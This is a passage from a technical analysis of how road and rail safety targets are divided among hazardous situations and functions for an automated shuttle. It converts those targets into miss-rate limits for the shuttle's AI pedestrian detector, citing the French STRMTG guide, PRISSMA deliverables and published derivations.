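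STRMTG works through a shorter case, in which a vehicle fails to slow down for a red light. The illustrative target is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the risk reduction factor is 0.1, so the hazardous situation may arise at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. The guide calls this quantity THR in one row and FSD in another, but both mean the TFR. The calculation uses the entire target for one situation. STRMTG mentions "other causes" beside the result and repeats in a footnote that the sum must not exceed the target. An engineer who overlooked these notes and copied the calculation into five rows would allow five times as many accidents as the target permits.

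### The effect of exposure and avoidance

The factor of 0.02 needs very good evidence because it makes the requirement on HS-1 fifty times less strict. The factor is based on the assumptions that, when the shuttle does not yield, the pedestrian is in its path on arrival in only one case out of twenty, and that somebody, usually the pedestrian, still prevents the collision in 60% of those cases.

The row for HS-1 in the hazard tables has the classes E4 and Ev3, which both have a standard value of 1. With these values, HS-1 could arise at most 2×10⁻⁸ times per hour, and perception's allowance for insufficiencies would fall from 3×10⁻⁷ to 6×10⁻⁹. STRMTG allows more precise exposure values, such as 0.33 for class E4, where experience provides significant data. But exposure stays at 1 if the hazardous situation has no time limit, which is why the row has class E4.

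The makers could reply that each case of HS-1 lasts a few seconds, even though the detector's weakness is permanent. This is a fair reading of the definition, since the rate then measures how often the shuttle fails to yield. An assessor might still reject it and use an exposure of 1. With the same 0.4 for avoidance, the allowance for insufficiencies would then be 1.5×10⁻⁸, one-twentieth of the allowance in the example.

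The average may also be wrong for the people the detector misses. Most pedestrians keep walking and look at the traffic, but the man picking up his keys does neither, so his risk reduction factor is close to 1. If one missed pedestrian in fifty behaves like him, the average factor rises from 0.02 to about 0.04, and the allowed rate of HS-1 halves. The real share could well be higher, because the detector handles unusual postures poorly. It would be better to treat people who stay on the crossing as a separate scenario with its own factor, which the first formula allows. The example keeps 0.02 for simplicity, so its results are somewhat too lenient.

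Another drawback of the standard classes is that a traffic situation that takes up 11% of running time instead of 9% falls into E4 instead of E3, which makes the requirement ten times stricter. For rail, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) does not allow minor changes in the assumptions of an explicit risk estimate to lead to significantly different requirements. Measured exposure values would avoid the problem, but a new shuttle service may not have them yet.

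Makers can also change the factor, because the formula limits the product of TFR and FRR. Suppose the shuttle slows down at every crossing, which gives people more time to react and lowers the chance of non-avoidance from 0.4 to 0.2. HS-1 may then arise up to 2×10⁻⁶ times per hour, and the allowance for perception doubles with no change to the detector. At a low enough speed, the collision would be unlikely to kill anyone, and the target for non-fatal accidents would apply instead.

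### Dividing the target among hazardous situations

STRMTG requires the sum over all hazardous situations to stay within the target but does not specify how to divide the target among them. Equal shares are the simplest choice, and aviation has long used them. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a general objective of less than one accident per ten million flight hours from all aircraft systems together. Assuming a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

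With equal shares, the result depends on how finely the analysts divided the problem. If the shuttle's team merged two of its five situations into one, the merged situation would get 2.5×10⁻⁸ instead of the 4×10⁻⁸ that the two had together, although nothing about the shuttle had changed. The team can correct this by moving some of the allowance from a situation that is easy to prevent to one that is hard, which leaves the total unchanged.

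A hazardous situation that nobody thought of gets no share of the target, but it still causes accidents. If the five known situations use the full 1×10⁻⁷, any sixth one takes the shuttle over its target. Analysts cannot prove that their list is complete, so it seems sensible to reserve part of the target, perhaps a tenth. STRMTG does not ask for this, though a safety margin on the accident target would have the same effect.

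### Dividing a hazardous situation among functions

STRMTG suggests giving the functions either equal shares or shares that reflect how complex each function is and what experience there is with it. Perception's 40% share follows the second approach. It is reasonable to allow perception more malfunctions than the other functions because the shuttle has to recognise people of every size and posture in every light, while its brakes do much the same thing each time.

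According to Table 3, the guide's summary of the steps, engineers should verify that "TFR < Σi TFDR(i)", meaning that the functions' rates add up to more than the tolerable rate of the hazardous situation. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the chapter's text and formula make the two equal. To be safe, the functions' rates must add up to no more than the TFR, so following the printed inequality would be dangerous. Suppose only two functions could cause HS-1 and each could malfunction 8×10⁻⁷ times per hour. Their sum of 1.6×10⁻⁶ is greater than the TFR of 1×10⁻⁶, so the allocation would pass the printed test, although HS-1 could arise 60% more often than it should. A correct allocation of 5×10⁻⁷ each would fail the test.

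#### Independence

The formula for functions holds only if a malfunction of one function does not influence another. If a malfunction of function A can make function B malfunction, STRMTG counts only A in the sum. On the shuttle, if the detection function misses a pedestrian, the function that predicts where people will walk will miss that pedestrian too. If the team deducted this error from both functions' allowances, it would count the error twice.

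However, leaving B out altogether can be a mistake. The prediction function can go wrong even when detection is correct, for example by wrongly expecting a pedestrian to stop at the kerb. If the team drops prediction from the sum because detection can affect it, no target limits these errors. STRMTG asks for a check of the functional architecture, which may lead to a finer breakdown of the functions. For prediction, this could mean separating errors caused by wrong input from errors made with correct input, and counting only the latter.

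Double counting in a sum makes the requirements stricter than necessary, which costs money but does not endanger anyone. Engineers can dangerously underestimate the risk when an accident requires two functions to malfunction together and they multiply the two probabilities. Suppose the normal braking decision misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and an emergency braking function also misses one in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. If both rely on the same camera picture, the true figure could be close to one in 1,000. Engineers therefore need evidence that the two functions do not share a cause of error before they multiply the probabilities.

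#### The strictest target wins

A hazardous situation often falls under several targets. HS-1 can kill at normal speed and injure at low speed, and a specific target may also cover collisions at crossings. STRMTG requires the rate of HS-1 to satisfy the most demanding of the resulting limits. In the raw French figures for urban public transport, non-fatal accidents are about 20 times as frequent as fatal ones, so the non-fatal target is much looser. The non-fatal target would set the limit for HS-1 only if HS-1 were more than about 20 times as likely to injure without killing as to kill.

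The same rule applies to functions. Missing a pedestrian can lead to HS-1, but it can also cause the shuttle to pull away from a stop while somebody is bending down in front of it. Suppose the second situation alone would allow perception 9×10⁻⁷ malfunctions per hour. Perception still has to meet the 4×10⁻⁷ from HS-1, because the shuttle uses the same perception function at crossings and at stops. The unused 5×10⁻⁷ can go to other functions that might cause the shuttle to pull away.

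### Failures and insufficiencies

Engineers handle the two parts of perception's allowance differently. They convert the rate for failures, 1×10⁻⁷ per hour, into an integrity level using the tables in standards such as ISO 26262 for cars or EN 50126 for railways. In the French red-light example, a hazardous situation with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour corresponds to ASIL C, the second-highest of the four car levels. If subsystems follow different standards, the team has to resolve any inconsistencies between them.

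The target rate covers only random failures, such as an electronic component burning out. For systematic failures, which include software faults, the standards prescribe ways of working instead of a rate. A programming error is either in the code or not, and component data can't be used to predict how often it will cause a failure.

STRMTG uses the word "rate" for insufficiencies only for convenience. The makers translate the 3×10⁻⁷ figure into requirements on their analyses, verification and tests, which must be sufficient for that figure. The guide leaves the details to standards such as ISO 21448. Whether the figure is meaningful for a trained model is disputed.

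There is also no rule for dividing the allowance between failures and insufficiencies. The shuttle's team gives three quarters to insufficiencies because it expects a trained perception function to be wrong more often than broken. The formula also applies the same risk reduction factor to both, which is questionable. A camera can break at any moment, and the shuttle should then stop within seconds, probably with nobody near, whereas the perception function can only miss a pedestrian who is already there. A more careful allocation would treat failures and insufficiencies as separate scenarios and give each its own exposure.

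### Rail's fixed design targets

European rail law also sets limits per hour, but for single functions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) calls a failure "improbable" if it occurs at most 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour, and "highly improbable" at 10⁻⁹ or less. The required level depends on the accident that the failure could directly cause:

- For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the failure must be improbable.
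- For a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, it must be highly improbable.

Once the makers have shown this and have controlled systematic faults with suitable processes, they do not have to reduce the risk further. The European Commission added the 10⁻⁷ limit to the older 10⁻⁹ limit in 2015 to help member states accept each other's assessments.

Comparing these numbers with the shuttle's accident target would be a mistake, because they apply to failures of a function, not accidents, and the European Commission excludes their use as overall targets for a country's railway. The closest equivalent on the shuttle is the failure rate allowed for perception. A collision with one pedestrian would be a critical accident, so by strict analogy the limit would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same as in the example. The match is a coincidence, because the shuttle's figure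 would change with the number of hazardous situations or the habits of pedestrians, whereas a rail engineer knows the design target before the analysis begins. However, the rail limit does not get stricter when a train has more functions that could kill someone, so it does not control the total risk by itself.

Rail allows some flexibility. "Directly" means that no other failure has to occur before the accident. If one does, the makers may use a less demanding target, provided they show that barriers outside the system keep safety at the same level. They may also use a less demanding target for a specific hazard if they can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. EPSF concludes from this that the real minimum is to avoid any loss of safety. A member state can also use a national rule to demand more than the harmonised target if it needs to do so to maintain its existing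 level of safety.

As in the French road method, the rail calculation excludes purely mechanical parts. But it has no separate allowance for functional insufficiencies. Rail defines a systematic failure as one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs or environmental conditions. A detector that misses people when the sun is low would fit this definition fairly well. Makers control such failures through safety and quality processes that match the design target, and do not give them a separate rate.

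### When there are no usable accident data

For some accidents, the records are too sparse, or too different from the planned service, to support a target. The makers then rate each hazardous situation with the risk matrix instead of dividing a budget among the functions. The French guide does this for its three fire examples: a burning car at the roadside, smoke from a door motor and smoke from a seat cover.

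The burning car is also a perception problem. The shuttle recognises the car as an obstacle but does not recognise that it is on fire. It steers around the car, which explodes as the shuttle passes. STRMTG rates this as potentially fatal, hard to avoid and rare (less than once a year). The measures include a function that detects fires near the path, an immediate stop when it detects one, and an emergency exit. The team may therefore have to meet a numerical limit for missed pedestrians and a non-numerical requirement for missed fires, even if both tasks use the same camera.

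STRMTG allows this route only when a lack of usable data makes a numerical target impossible, and it requires the matrix to reflect the numerical targets that exist for other accidents. The accepted likelihood of a fatal scenario must also be broadly consistent with the figures in safety standards, such as the 10⁻⁹ per hour that EN 50126 gives for functional failures with catastrophic consequences.

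## How much of the safety performance rests on the AI?

Functional insufficiencies of the shuttle's perception may cause HS-1, "shuttle does not yield", at most 3×10⁻⁷ times per hour. The people who train the detector can't do much with this figure, because it applies to perception as a whole, it counts hours in which the street may be empty, and a test on labelled pictures does not produce a number of malfunctions per hour. The engineers therefore have to go back to the finished tables and work out what they imply for the detector alone.

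PRISSMA's deliverable on approval covers the first part of this work. According to Douchain and Arbaretier, the deductive analysis serves to allocate safety requirements, as occurrence rates that depend on how critical an event is, and to compare the results with the safety objectives. The analysis of functions and their failure modes then leads to a safety target for each function. (They use the word "post-processing" for something else, the later analysis of data recorded in service, including drives without any incident. These recordings are useful here too, because they can show whether assumptions such as the number of pedestrians per hour were right.)

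Going from a function to a model takes a few more steps. The following sequence combines the French allocation with what EPSF requires of a learned component in rail:

1. Select every row in which a learned component is among the causes.
2. Group these rows by the output that is wrong.
3. Give credit for other barriers that would stop the error from causing harm.
4. If several rows limit the same output, keep the strictest limit.
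5. Express the limit in a quantity that somebody can measure on the component.

It helps to choose the quantity early, because engineers can only compare or multiply limits that are in compatible units.

### Which rows and which outputs

The engineers make most of the selection by searching the hazard register for rows that name the detector as a cause, but this misses some relevant rows. In STRMTG's sample row, the cause is a construction machine that hides a pedestrian. Suppose the makers respond by requiring the detector to mark, within half a second, anyone who steps out from behind an obstacle. Safety in that row then depends on the detector, although the detector did not cause the problem. The engineers should therefore also search the safety requirements column and look for functions that use the detector's output, such as predicting where people will walk.

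Sometimes it is unclear whether the learned component is one of the causes. Douchain and Arbaretier reproduce a decision table for sorting incidents, near misses and accidents after a drive. An engineer enters, among other things, whether the shuttle reacted within a second, whether a sensor or its AI went wrong, and whether the shuttle was inside its design domain. The result is an instruction, such as to diagnose the AI or to carry out a conventional fault diagnosis. For several combinations, the table has only question marks instead of an instruction. It seems best to keep an unclear row in the selection, since the engineers can still remove it later.

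For the grouping, EPSF treats the unit that contains the model as a black box. The makers describe the unit's inputs and outputs, and what the rest of the system does with each output. They then need a maximum probability, within the domain of use, for each wrong output that could lead to a hazardous situation.

In EPSF's obstacle example, this simplifies the problem from six possible model outputs to three train actions: carrying on, braking or speeding up.

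| What is really ahead | Output "no obstacle" | Output "human", "animal", "tree" or "rock" | Output "smoke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct | Needless emergency stop | Speeds up for no reason |
| A human, animal, tree or rock | Hits it at normal speed | Brakes, even if the model confuses the four | Hits it at a higher speed |
| Smoke from a fire | Does not hurry past the fire | Stops beside the fire | Correct |

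An error changes the train's response only if the AI's output or the actual situation is "no obstacle" or "smoke", so only the correctness of these two outputs matters to the safety case.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

Overall accuracy is the share of all pictures that a model classifies correctly, whatever the consequences of the errors. Suppose engineers test two models for the train on 6,000 pictures, 1,000 of each kind. The first model makes 300 errors, so its accuracy is 95%, but it only confuses humans, animals, trees and rocks with one another, and the train would still brake for every obstacle in the test. The second model makes 60 errors and reaches 99%, but every error is a human classified as "no obstacle", so the train would not brake for 6% of the people.

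Measuring each output separately solves this problem, but "the accuracy of 'no obstacle'" can mean two things. The first is how often the track is clear when the model answers "no obstacle". If one picture in 100,000 contains an obstacle, a useless model that always gives this answer is right 99.999% of the time. The second is how often the model answers "no obstacle" when there is an obstacle, which the useless model does every time. The safety case needs the second quantity. EPSF's general requirement of an accuracy level for each output allows both readings, so the makers should state which one they mean.

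For the shuttle, the grouping gives three main entries:

| Wrong output | Where it appears in the hazard tables | Quantity to limit |
|---|---|---|
| No usable mark for a pedestrian in the shuttle's path | HS-1; pulling away from a stop | Misses per encounter with a pedestrian |
| A mark where nobody is | Falls inside the shuttle; rear-end collisions | Needless hard braking per hour |
| A pedestrian at the kerb marked as a post | HS-1, if the person then steps out | Wrong classes per person waiting at the kerb |

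Douchain and Arbaretier note that AI software has no standard reliability measure yet. The candidates they list include the rates of false positives and false negatives, steady behaviour when the input changes slightly, correct behaviour just outside the intended conditions, and the share of reference scenarios that the model handles well. The first entry in the shuttle's table is a false negative rate. The other candidates can help explain why that rate is good or bad, but they cannot replace it because the hazard analysis sets no limits for them.

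### From hours to encounters

An encounter here is a situation in which a pedestrian will be in the shuttle's path when it arrives unless the shuttle yields. A miss is an encounter in which the shuttle has no usable mark early enough to stop. An error in marking one picture usually does not count as a miss.

"Early enough" depends on the brakes. For one shuttle service under test, Douchain and Arbaretier list a top speed of 20 km/h, normal braking of at most 3 m/s², and emergency braking of 9.81 m/s² when a collision is a second or less away. At 20 km/h, normal braking takes about 5 metres, and a reaction time of half a second adds almost 3 metres. So the detector has missed the pedestrian if it has produced no usable mark by the time the shuttle is 8 metres away. Emergency braking could stop the shuttle in less than 5 metres, including the reaction time, but standing passengers would probably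 fall.

Suppose the shuttle has 10 encounters per hour. The obvious calculation divides perception's allowance by this number:

3×10⁻⁷ ÷ 10 = 3×10⁻⁸ misses per encounter

This result is 20 times too lax. The 3×10⁻⁷ already includes credit for exposure, because the team assumed that somebody is in the shuttle's path in only 5% of cases where it does not yield. But the detector can only miss a pedestrian who is there, so exposure in an encounter is 1, and the team cannot count the 5% again.

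To correct the error, the engineers divide the number of fatal collisions the allowance was based on by the number that would happen if the detector missed everyone.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception's allowance for insufficiencies | From the allocation | 3×10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Fatal collisions behind this allowance | 3×10⁻⁷ × 0.02 | 6×10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Chance that a miss ends in a collision | 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 |
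| Collisions if the detector missed everyone | 10 × 0.4 | 4 per hour |
| Permitted misses per encounter | 6×10⁻⁹ ÷ 4 | 1.5×10⁻⁹ |

The permitted rate is one miss in about 670 million encounters. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have five million encounters a year, so it would be allowed to miss one pedestrian about every 130 years. That rate is too low for a road test to confirm directly.

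A looser count gives the same result. Suppose somebody is near the crossing during 200 approaches per hour, and one in twenty of these people is in the path when the shuttle arrives. That is again 10 encounters per hour in the strict sense. The exposure factor of 0.05 is legitimate with the loose count, and 3×10⁻⁷ ÷ 200 is 1.5×10⁻⁹. The team can use either count, but must not combine the strict count with the exposure factor.

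The conversion also settles the disagreement over whether exposure for HS-1 should be 0.05 or 1, because the choice changes the hourly figure but not the demand on the detector. Using 1 would cut perception's allowance to 1.5×10⁻⁸ per hour, which, divided by 10 encounters, is again 1.5×10⁻⁹.

The figure depends on how busy the street is. If the same shuttle moves to a route with 40 encounters per hour, the detector is allowed to miss only about 4×10⁻¹⁰ of them, although the accident target has not changed. The route description should therefore state the number of encounters, and the operator should check it against recordings from service.

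### Credit for a second detector

So far, the camera detector has had to meet the whole limit alone. Suppose the makers add a laser scanner, and the shuttle brakes if either device detects a pedestrian. The shuttle then fails to yield only if both miss the same person. The limit of 1.5×10⁻⁹ now applies to the pair, so the engineers get the camera's own limit by dividing that figure by the chance that the scanner misses a person the camera has missed.

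| Second detector | Misses allowed for the camera, per encounter | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5×10⁻⁹ | 670 million |
| Misses 1 in 10,000, independently of the camera | 1.5×10⁻⁵ | 67,000 |
| Misses 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses | 1.5×10⁻⁷ | 6.7 million |

The last two rows could describe the same scanner. Suppose glare causes 99% of the camera's misses. Glare does not affect the laser, so the scanner misses only 1 in 10,000 of these people. In the other 1% of cases, the person has fallen and lies below the plane that the laser sweeps, so the scanner always misses them. Altogether, the scanner misses about 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses. Hardly any pedestrians lie on the road, so in a test on ordinary pedestrians the scanner could still miss only 1 in 10,000. An engineer who used this test result would make the camera's requirement 100 times too lax.

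The European Commission's guidance on automated vehicles contains a similar mistake, in an example that Douchain and Arbaretier reproduce. In the example, the probability of a driving scenario is the product of the probabilities of its conditions. A frozen road (5%) in snowy weather (20%), with an animal close ahead and several other conditions, comes to 7.5×10⁻¹¹, which is supposed to be low enough to neglect. The listed probabilities multiply to 7.5×10⁻¹⁰. A more serious problem is that frozen roads and snow tend to occur together, so the probability of both could be as high as 5%, not 1%.

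The scanner also has to be working. If its faults go unnoticed for one hour in a thousand, the engineers cannot assume that it misses only 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If the software brakes only when both the camera and the scanner mark somebody, the shuttle keeps going if either one misses a pedestrian, so adding the scanner increases the number of missed pedestrians. Braking when either one marks somebody avoids this, but it adds the scanner's false alarms to the camera's, so the engineers have to check again that needless braking stays within its limit.

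The team can also take credit for other barriers, but it may count each one only once. The factor of 0.4 already includes the pedestrian's own reaction and any help from other people, so the team may not count a remote supervisor separately. If the shuttle slows down before the crossing and this reduces the factor from 0.4 to 0.2, the limit for perception rises to 3×10⁻⁹ misses per encounter.

The AI's share of the safety performance depends on what one counts. Perception's insufficiencies may cause 6×10⁻⁹ of the 2×10⁻⁷ fatal collisions per hour that the target permits, which is 3%. But a shuttle that detected no one would have four collisions per hour, so perception has to prevent all but about one in 670 million of them. With the scanner that misses 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses, the scanner reduces collisions by a factor of 100, and the camera must still reduce them by a factor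 of 6.7 million. The safety file should give both the 3% and the required reduction in collisions, because an assessor who saw only the 3% might conclude that the detector hardly matters.

### One limit from several rows

A missed pedestrian can also cause the shuttle to pull away from a stop while somebody is bending down in front of it. The allocation allowed perception 9×10⁻⁷ malfunctions per hour for this situation and 4×10⁻⁷ for HS-1, so the HS-1 limit was stricter by only a factor of about two.

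The difference is much larger per encounter. Suppose that somebody bends down in front of the waiting shuttle once in 20 hours, that the rate counts only cases in which a person is really there, and that three quarters of the rate is again allocated to insufficiencies. The detector may then miss 1.35×10⁻⁵ of these people, 9,000 times the share it may miss at the crossing. With other numbers of encounters, the row that is stricter per hour could even be the more lenient one per encounter. The engineers should therefore convert every row to a share per encounter before they pick the strictest.

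If the detector gets one limit for all pedestrians, it has to be the 1.5×10⁻⁹ from the crossing. The makers could instead write two limits, since a person bending down a metre from the camera looks different from someone on a crossing. Requiring the same performance for both would be wasteful if the risk does not justify it.

Separate limits can also make the requirement stricter where necessary. At the crossing, an average miss rate over all pedestrians does not show the higher risk to those in most danger. Suppose one pedestrian in fifty stays where he is, like the man picking up his keys, so that nobody prevents the collision, and the detector misses such people 100 times as often as others. To stay within 6×10⁻⁹ fatal collisions per hour, it may miss at most 2.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the ordinary pedestrians and 2.5×10⁻⁸ of those who stay put. The average over both groups is 7.5×10⁻¹⁰, half the figure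 from the simple calculation. About five in six of the remaining collisions would involve somebody who had stayed put.

A detector could meet an average limit of 1.5×10⁻⁹ and still cause twice the permitted number of collisions. EPSF asks for an accuracy level within a stated domain of use. This is a sensible minimum, but for the shuttle it would be safer to state a separate level for each group of people with a different chance of escape.

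### Two published derivations

No standard procedure exists for this work. Marliere, Habib and colleagues state in *Evidence to be Provided on the Development Process*, another PRISSMA deliverable, that no overall method yet exists for demonstrating the safety of AI-based systems. They also warn that a performance evaluation does not prove safety by itself, since it shows only that the system behaves as specified. A detector that meets a wrongly derived limit would still pass. Two published examples show how other engineers have derived their limits.

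#### An underwater vehicle

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables and then docks by itself. A HAZOP study examines, among other things, the data passed from object detection to path planning. Under the guide words "wrong value", it lists a misclassified object as the cause and erratic navigation or a collision with the pipeline as possible consequences.

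One HAZOP entry can have several causes and several consequences, so it does not convert directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore write out the chain of events between each cause and its consequence. Each chain becomes a path in the tree, with logic gates that show how the vehicle's other parts tolerate the error or pass it on. Engineers can then set a tolerable probability for the accident at the top and try different probabilities at the bottom to find ones compatible with it. The classifier's probability covers only misclassifications that affect safety. If the classifier cannot reach that probability, the engineers retrain it or improve another component.

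The method is close to what the shuttle's engineers do, but the tree for the underwater vehicle has no number at the top. Dong and colleagues would like to use the performance of human divers and remote operators as the reference, but there are too few data on it, whereas the French road method can start from police records. The method therefore defines where a requirement for this vehicle belongs, but does not give its value.

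They do give figures for the other end of the chain, the measurement of a classifier. Their measure is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate two probabilities for each cell, and add up the products:

probability of misclassification = Σᵢ (chance that the next input falls in cell i × chance of an error in cell i)

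This approach was tried on an artificial task set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. The trial used 62,500 cells.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Error rate on the test set | 0.0180 |
| Error rate averaged over all cells equally | 0.002982 |
| Error rate weighted by how often inputs fall in each cell | 0.004891 |
| Upper bound for the weighted rate, at 97.5% confidence | 0.004899 |

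The weighted rate is 64% higher than the equal average because the model errs mostly near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also most common. Similarly, if the shuttle's detector performs poorly when the sun is low and the route is busiest in the early evening, an average that weighs all hours of the day equally will understate its error rate.

In this example, the test error was nearly four times the weighted rate, but engineers cannot assume that it will always overestimate that rate. On two sets of real images, with models trained in the ordinary way, the equal average was worse than the test error.

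If the points in the square were traffic lights, only a red light classified as green would be dangerous. Dong and colleagues count both kinds of error for simplicity, so the table does not show the rate of dangerous errors alone, which a safety case would need. The upper bound is very close to the estimate, but this is little evidence of performance on a real road. The bound holds only if the collected data match the conditions of use and the labels assumed for cells without data are right.

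Their measure also treats successive inputs as independent. This is reasonable for random points but not for successive pictures of the same pedestrian, so for the shuttle it is better to count encounters. Dong and colleagues work out the argument only for classification and leave position, timing and tracking for later, although errors in any of these can cause the shuttle to miss a pedestrian in the sense used above.

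#### A stop-sign detector

Hawkins begins with a conventional vehicle safety analysis, which gives a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the vehicle is likely to pass in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing a single sign. Hawkins publishes neither number.

The division does not repeat the error that made the shuttle's first result 20 times too lax, because the stop sign is not the person at risk. The probability that another vehicle is crossing the junction at that moment is separate, so an exposure factor for it is still valid after the conversion. With pedestrians, the object the detector has to find is also the person who may get hurt, so it is easy to count the same probability twice.

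The next step converts the requirement for signs into one for individual pictures. The camera takes many pictures of each sign, and the system's designers decide how many correct detections the driving software needs before it acts. The vehicle's top speed and its braking on a bad road determine how far from the sign the software must act. The detector must therefore find a stop sign, in the right place, in 95% of the pictures that contain one within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and cap the position error at 1.2 metres.

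Hawkins then combines all three into one score, mean average precision. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes overlap with the true ones. The detector must score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, and sign obstruction or damage.

This derivation goes further than the one for the underwater vehicle, because a developer could start work with the result. But each conversion loses some information. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera that takes ten pictures per second would record about 58 pictures of each sign. A detector that misses two of the 58 for every sign meets the 95% requirement and is probably harmless. But a detector also meets it if it finds 19 of 20 signs perfectly but misses the other in every picture, and the car will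 drive past that sign without stopping. A limit on the number of misses per sign would rule out the second detector.

The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. In Hawkins' wording, the detector must not detect a sign that isn't there "with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the detector must be right in more than 99% of frames. At ten frames per second, it could still report up to 360 false signs an hour, which is acceptable only if the software waits for several detections in a row. It could also mean that the detector must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, which would allow any number of false signs at 98%.

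The single score can also hide a failure to meet the first requirement. A detector that finds only 90% of the signs, but makes no false marks and draws every box perfectly, can score 0.90 even though it misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement permits. Hawkins requires a justification that the chosen threshold satisfies all three requirements, which should reveal the problem, but it seems simpler to specify and test the three limits separately. The combined score is convenient and harmless when developers have dozens of candidate models to rank.

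## What justifies the share given to the AI?

The calculation allows insufficiencies in the shuttle's perception to cause at most 3% of the permitted fatal collisions. An assessor can check every step of it and still wonder why the makers rely on a trained model to this extent, and why the figure is 3% rather than 1% or 10%.

The assessor also has to consider how the makers state the detector's duty. They can state it as an error rate, a level of rigour in development, or a list of things the developers must do. A project can justify the share well and still state the duty in a form that nobody can check.

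### What PRISSMA requires in the file

Hussain, Caritey and colleagues, in *Integration of AI Specifications into Design Standards*, PRISSMA's deliverable 6.5, list requirements for automated shuttles and delivery robots. Four of them concern the share. The makers must:

- document how they allocate performance;
- document the hazard analysis so that it shows how AI components may produce feared events;
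- process the results further, to highlight how much performance they allocate to the AI;
- document how they demonstrate or justify the allocated performance.

All four requirements are about documentation, and none of them helps to tell a good reason from a bad one. Hussain and colleagues are reluctant to prescribe what evidence to provide, because a strict list could limit manufacturers and hinder innovation. They want all the data relevant to the particular AI and all the tests the manufacturer used. This is sensible while designs differ so much, but a project could meet the requirements by documenting a weak argument well.

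In deliverable 8.3, Douchain and Arbaretier go a little further by requiring the company to justify the acceptance criterion for each requirement on the AI and to document its design assumptions, including statistical ones that may change over time. If the company develops the AI for a customer, it must also check before development begins that it can meet the requirements.

*Final Report on the Impact of AI in System Engineering Choices* (Gava, Deliverable 8.15) is more pessimistic. It points out that engineers can estimate a system's mean time between failures from the figures for its parts, but cannot yet derive the quality assurance of a system from that of its AI components. Taken literally, this would rule out most arguments for the share given to the AI. It seems right about development processes, since knowing that two components were developed well does not tell engineers how often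 the combined system will miss a pedestrian. But if they have measured how often the camera misses pedestrians and how often the scanner misses those same pedestrians, they can multiply the two rates to find how often both miss.

### Architecture and independence

The best reason to trust a trained model with part of the risk is that the system does not depend on it alone. Hussain and colleagues adopt a rule from UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, that a single perception malfunction without a failure should not lead to a hazardous event. The shuttle with one camera breaks this rule, because missing the crouching man is enough to cause HS-1, "shuttle does not yield". The rule contains "should", so the makers could depart from it, but only with a very good reason.

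Another of their rules is that if a necessary AI component fails, the vehicle must still be able to carry out an emergency or minimal-risk manoeuvre without it. This covers a crashed computer but not a failure to detect the crouching man, because a missed pedestrian does not trigger the manoeuvre.

Gava assumes that the shuttles must operate safely even when the infrastructure or remote supervision is not working. The makers therefore cannot rely on a roadside camera to compensate for a weak detector, unless the shuttles slow down or stop when they lose the connection.

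A laser scanner on the shuttle would satisfy the rule on single malfunctions. To support the claim that it misses only 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses, engineers must collect cases in which the camera missed somebody and check whether the scanner found the person. If it did so in all of 300 cases, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 in 100. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 such cases, which few projects will have. The cases must also resemble the camera's misses in service, so 300 scenes with glare would not support a claim about people lying on the road.

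Different sensors can still make the same mistakes. If the scanner's software is also a trained model, its developers may have saved work by copying the labels that the camera's detector produced. Anyone the detector missed would then be unlabelled in the scanner's training data, and the scanner's model would learn to ignore the same people. An assessor should ask where the labels came from as well as which sensors the shuttle has.

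*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to organise such doubts. Its templates, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, include an architecture with a safety monitor and generic "argument defeaters", or reasons why an argument might not hold. The copied labels would be a defeater for the claim that the scanner is independent.

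### Alternatives, feasibility and experience

Hussain and colleagues suggest that auditors ask how the company targets the added value of AI in the product. To answer, the makers have to compare the shuttle with one without the trained model.

Suppose the shuttle had only the scanner and a fixed rule to brake for anything in its lane taller than 30 cm. It would find most pedestrians in any light, and an engineer could read the rule and change it. But it would also brake for cardboard boxes, and hard braking can injure standing passengers. The makers might therefore add the AI camera detector to tell people from boxes, mainly to prevent needless stops.

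The AI detector's share of the risk depends on how much control it has over the braking. If it can cancel the scanner's braking, a missed pedestrian is dangerous again, and the makers can no longer claim the risk reduction from the scanner. If it can only choose between gentle and hard braking, and gentle braking is enough to stop in time, they can still claim most of that reduction.

The lack of a conventional alternative is a weaker argument. It explains why the makers use a trained model, but not why the model is good enough. If nothing can detect pedestrians well enough on a street, the shuttle should drive more slowly there or take another route.

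Feasibility has a similar weakness as a justification, because the number of acceptable collisions does not depend on what today's detectors can do. If the best available detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000, the makers have a reason to change the shuttle but not the target. Still, a requirement that no developer can meet helps nobody, and Douchain and Arbaretier warn that a safety threshold can be overly ambitious or can discourage further progress.

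Experience in service is better evidence, but it is still limited. The French guide requires a reference system to have a record of at least two years, in which a fleet of 100 shuttles has about ten million encounters. If complete recordings showed no missed pedestrian, the true rate of misses would be at most 3 in 10 million encounters, with 95% confidence. This is twice the limit of 1.5×10⁻⁷ for a camera backed up by the scanner, and 200 times the limit for a camera alone. Two years without a miss would therefore come close to supporting the share given to the AI in the first design, but would provide little support for the share in the second.

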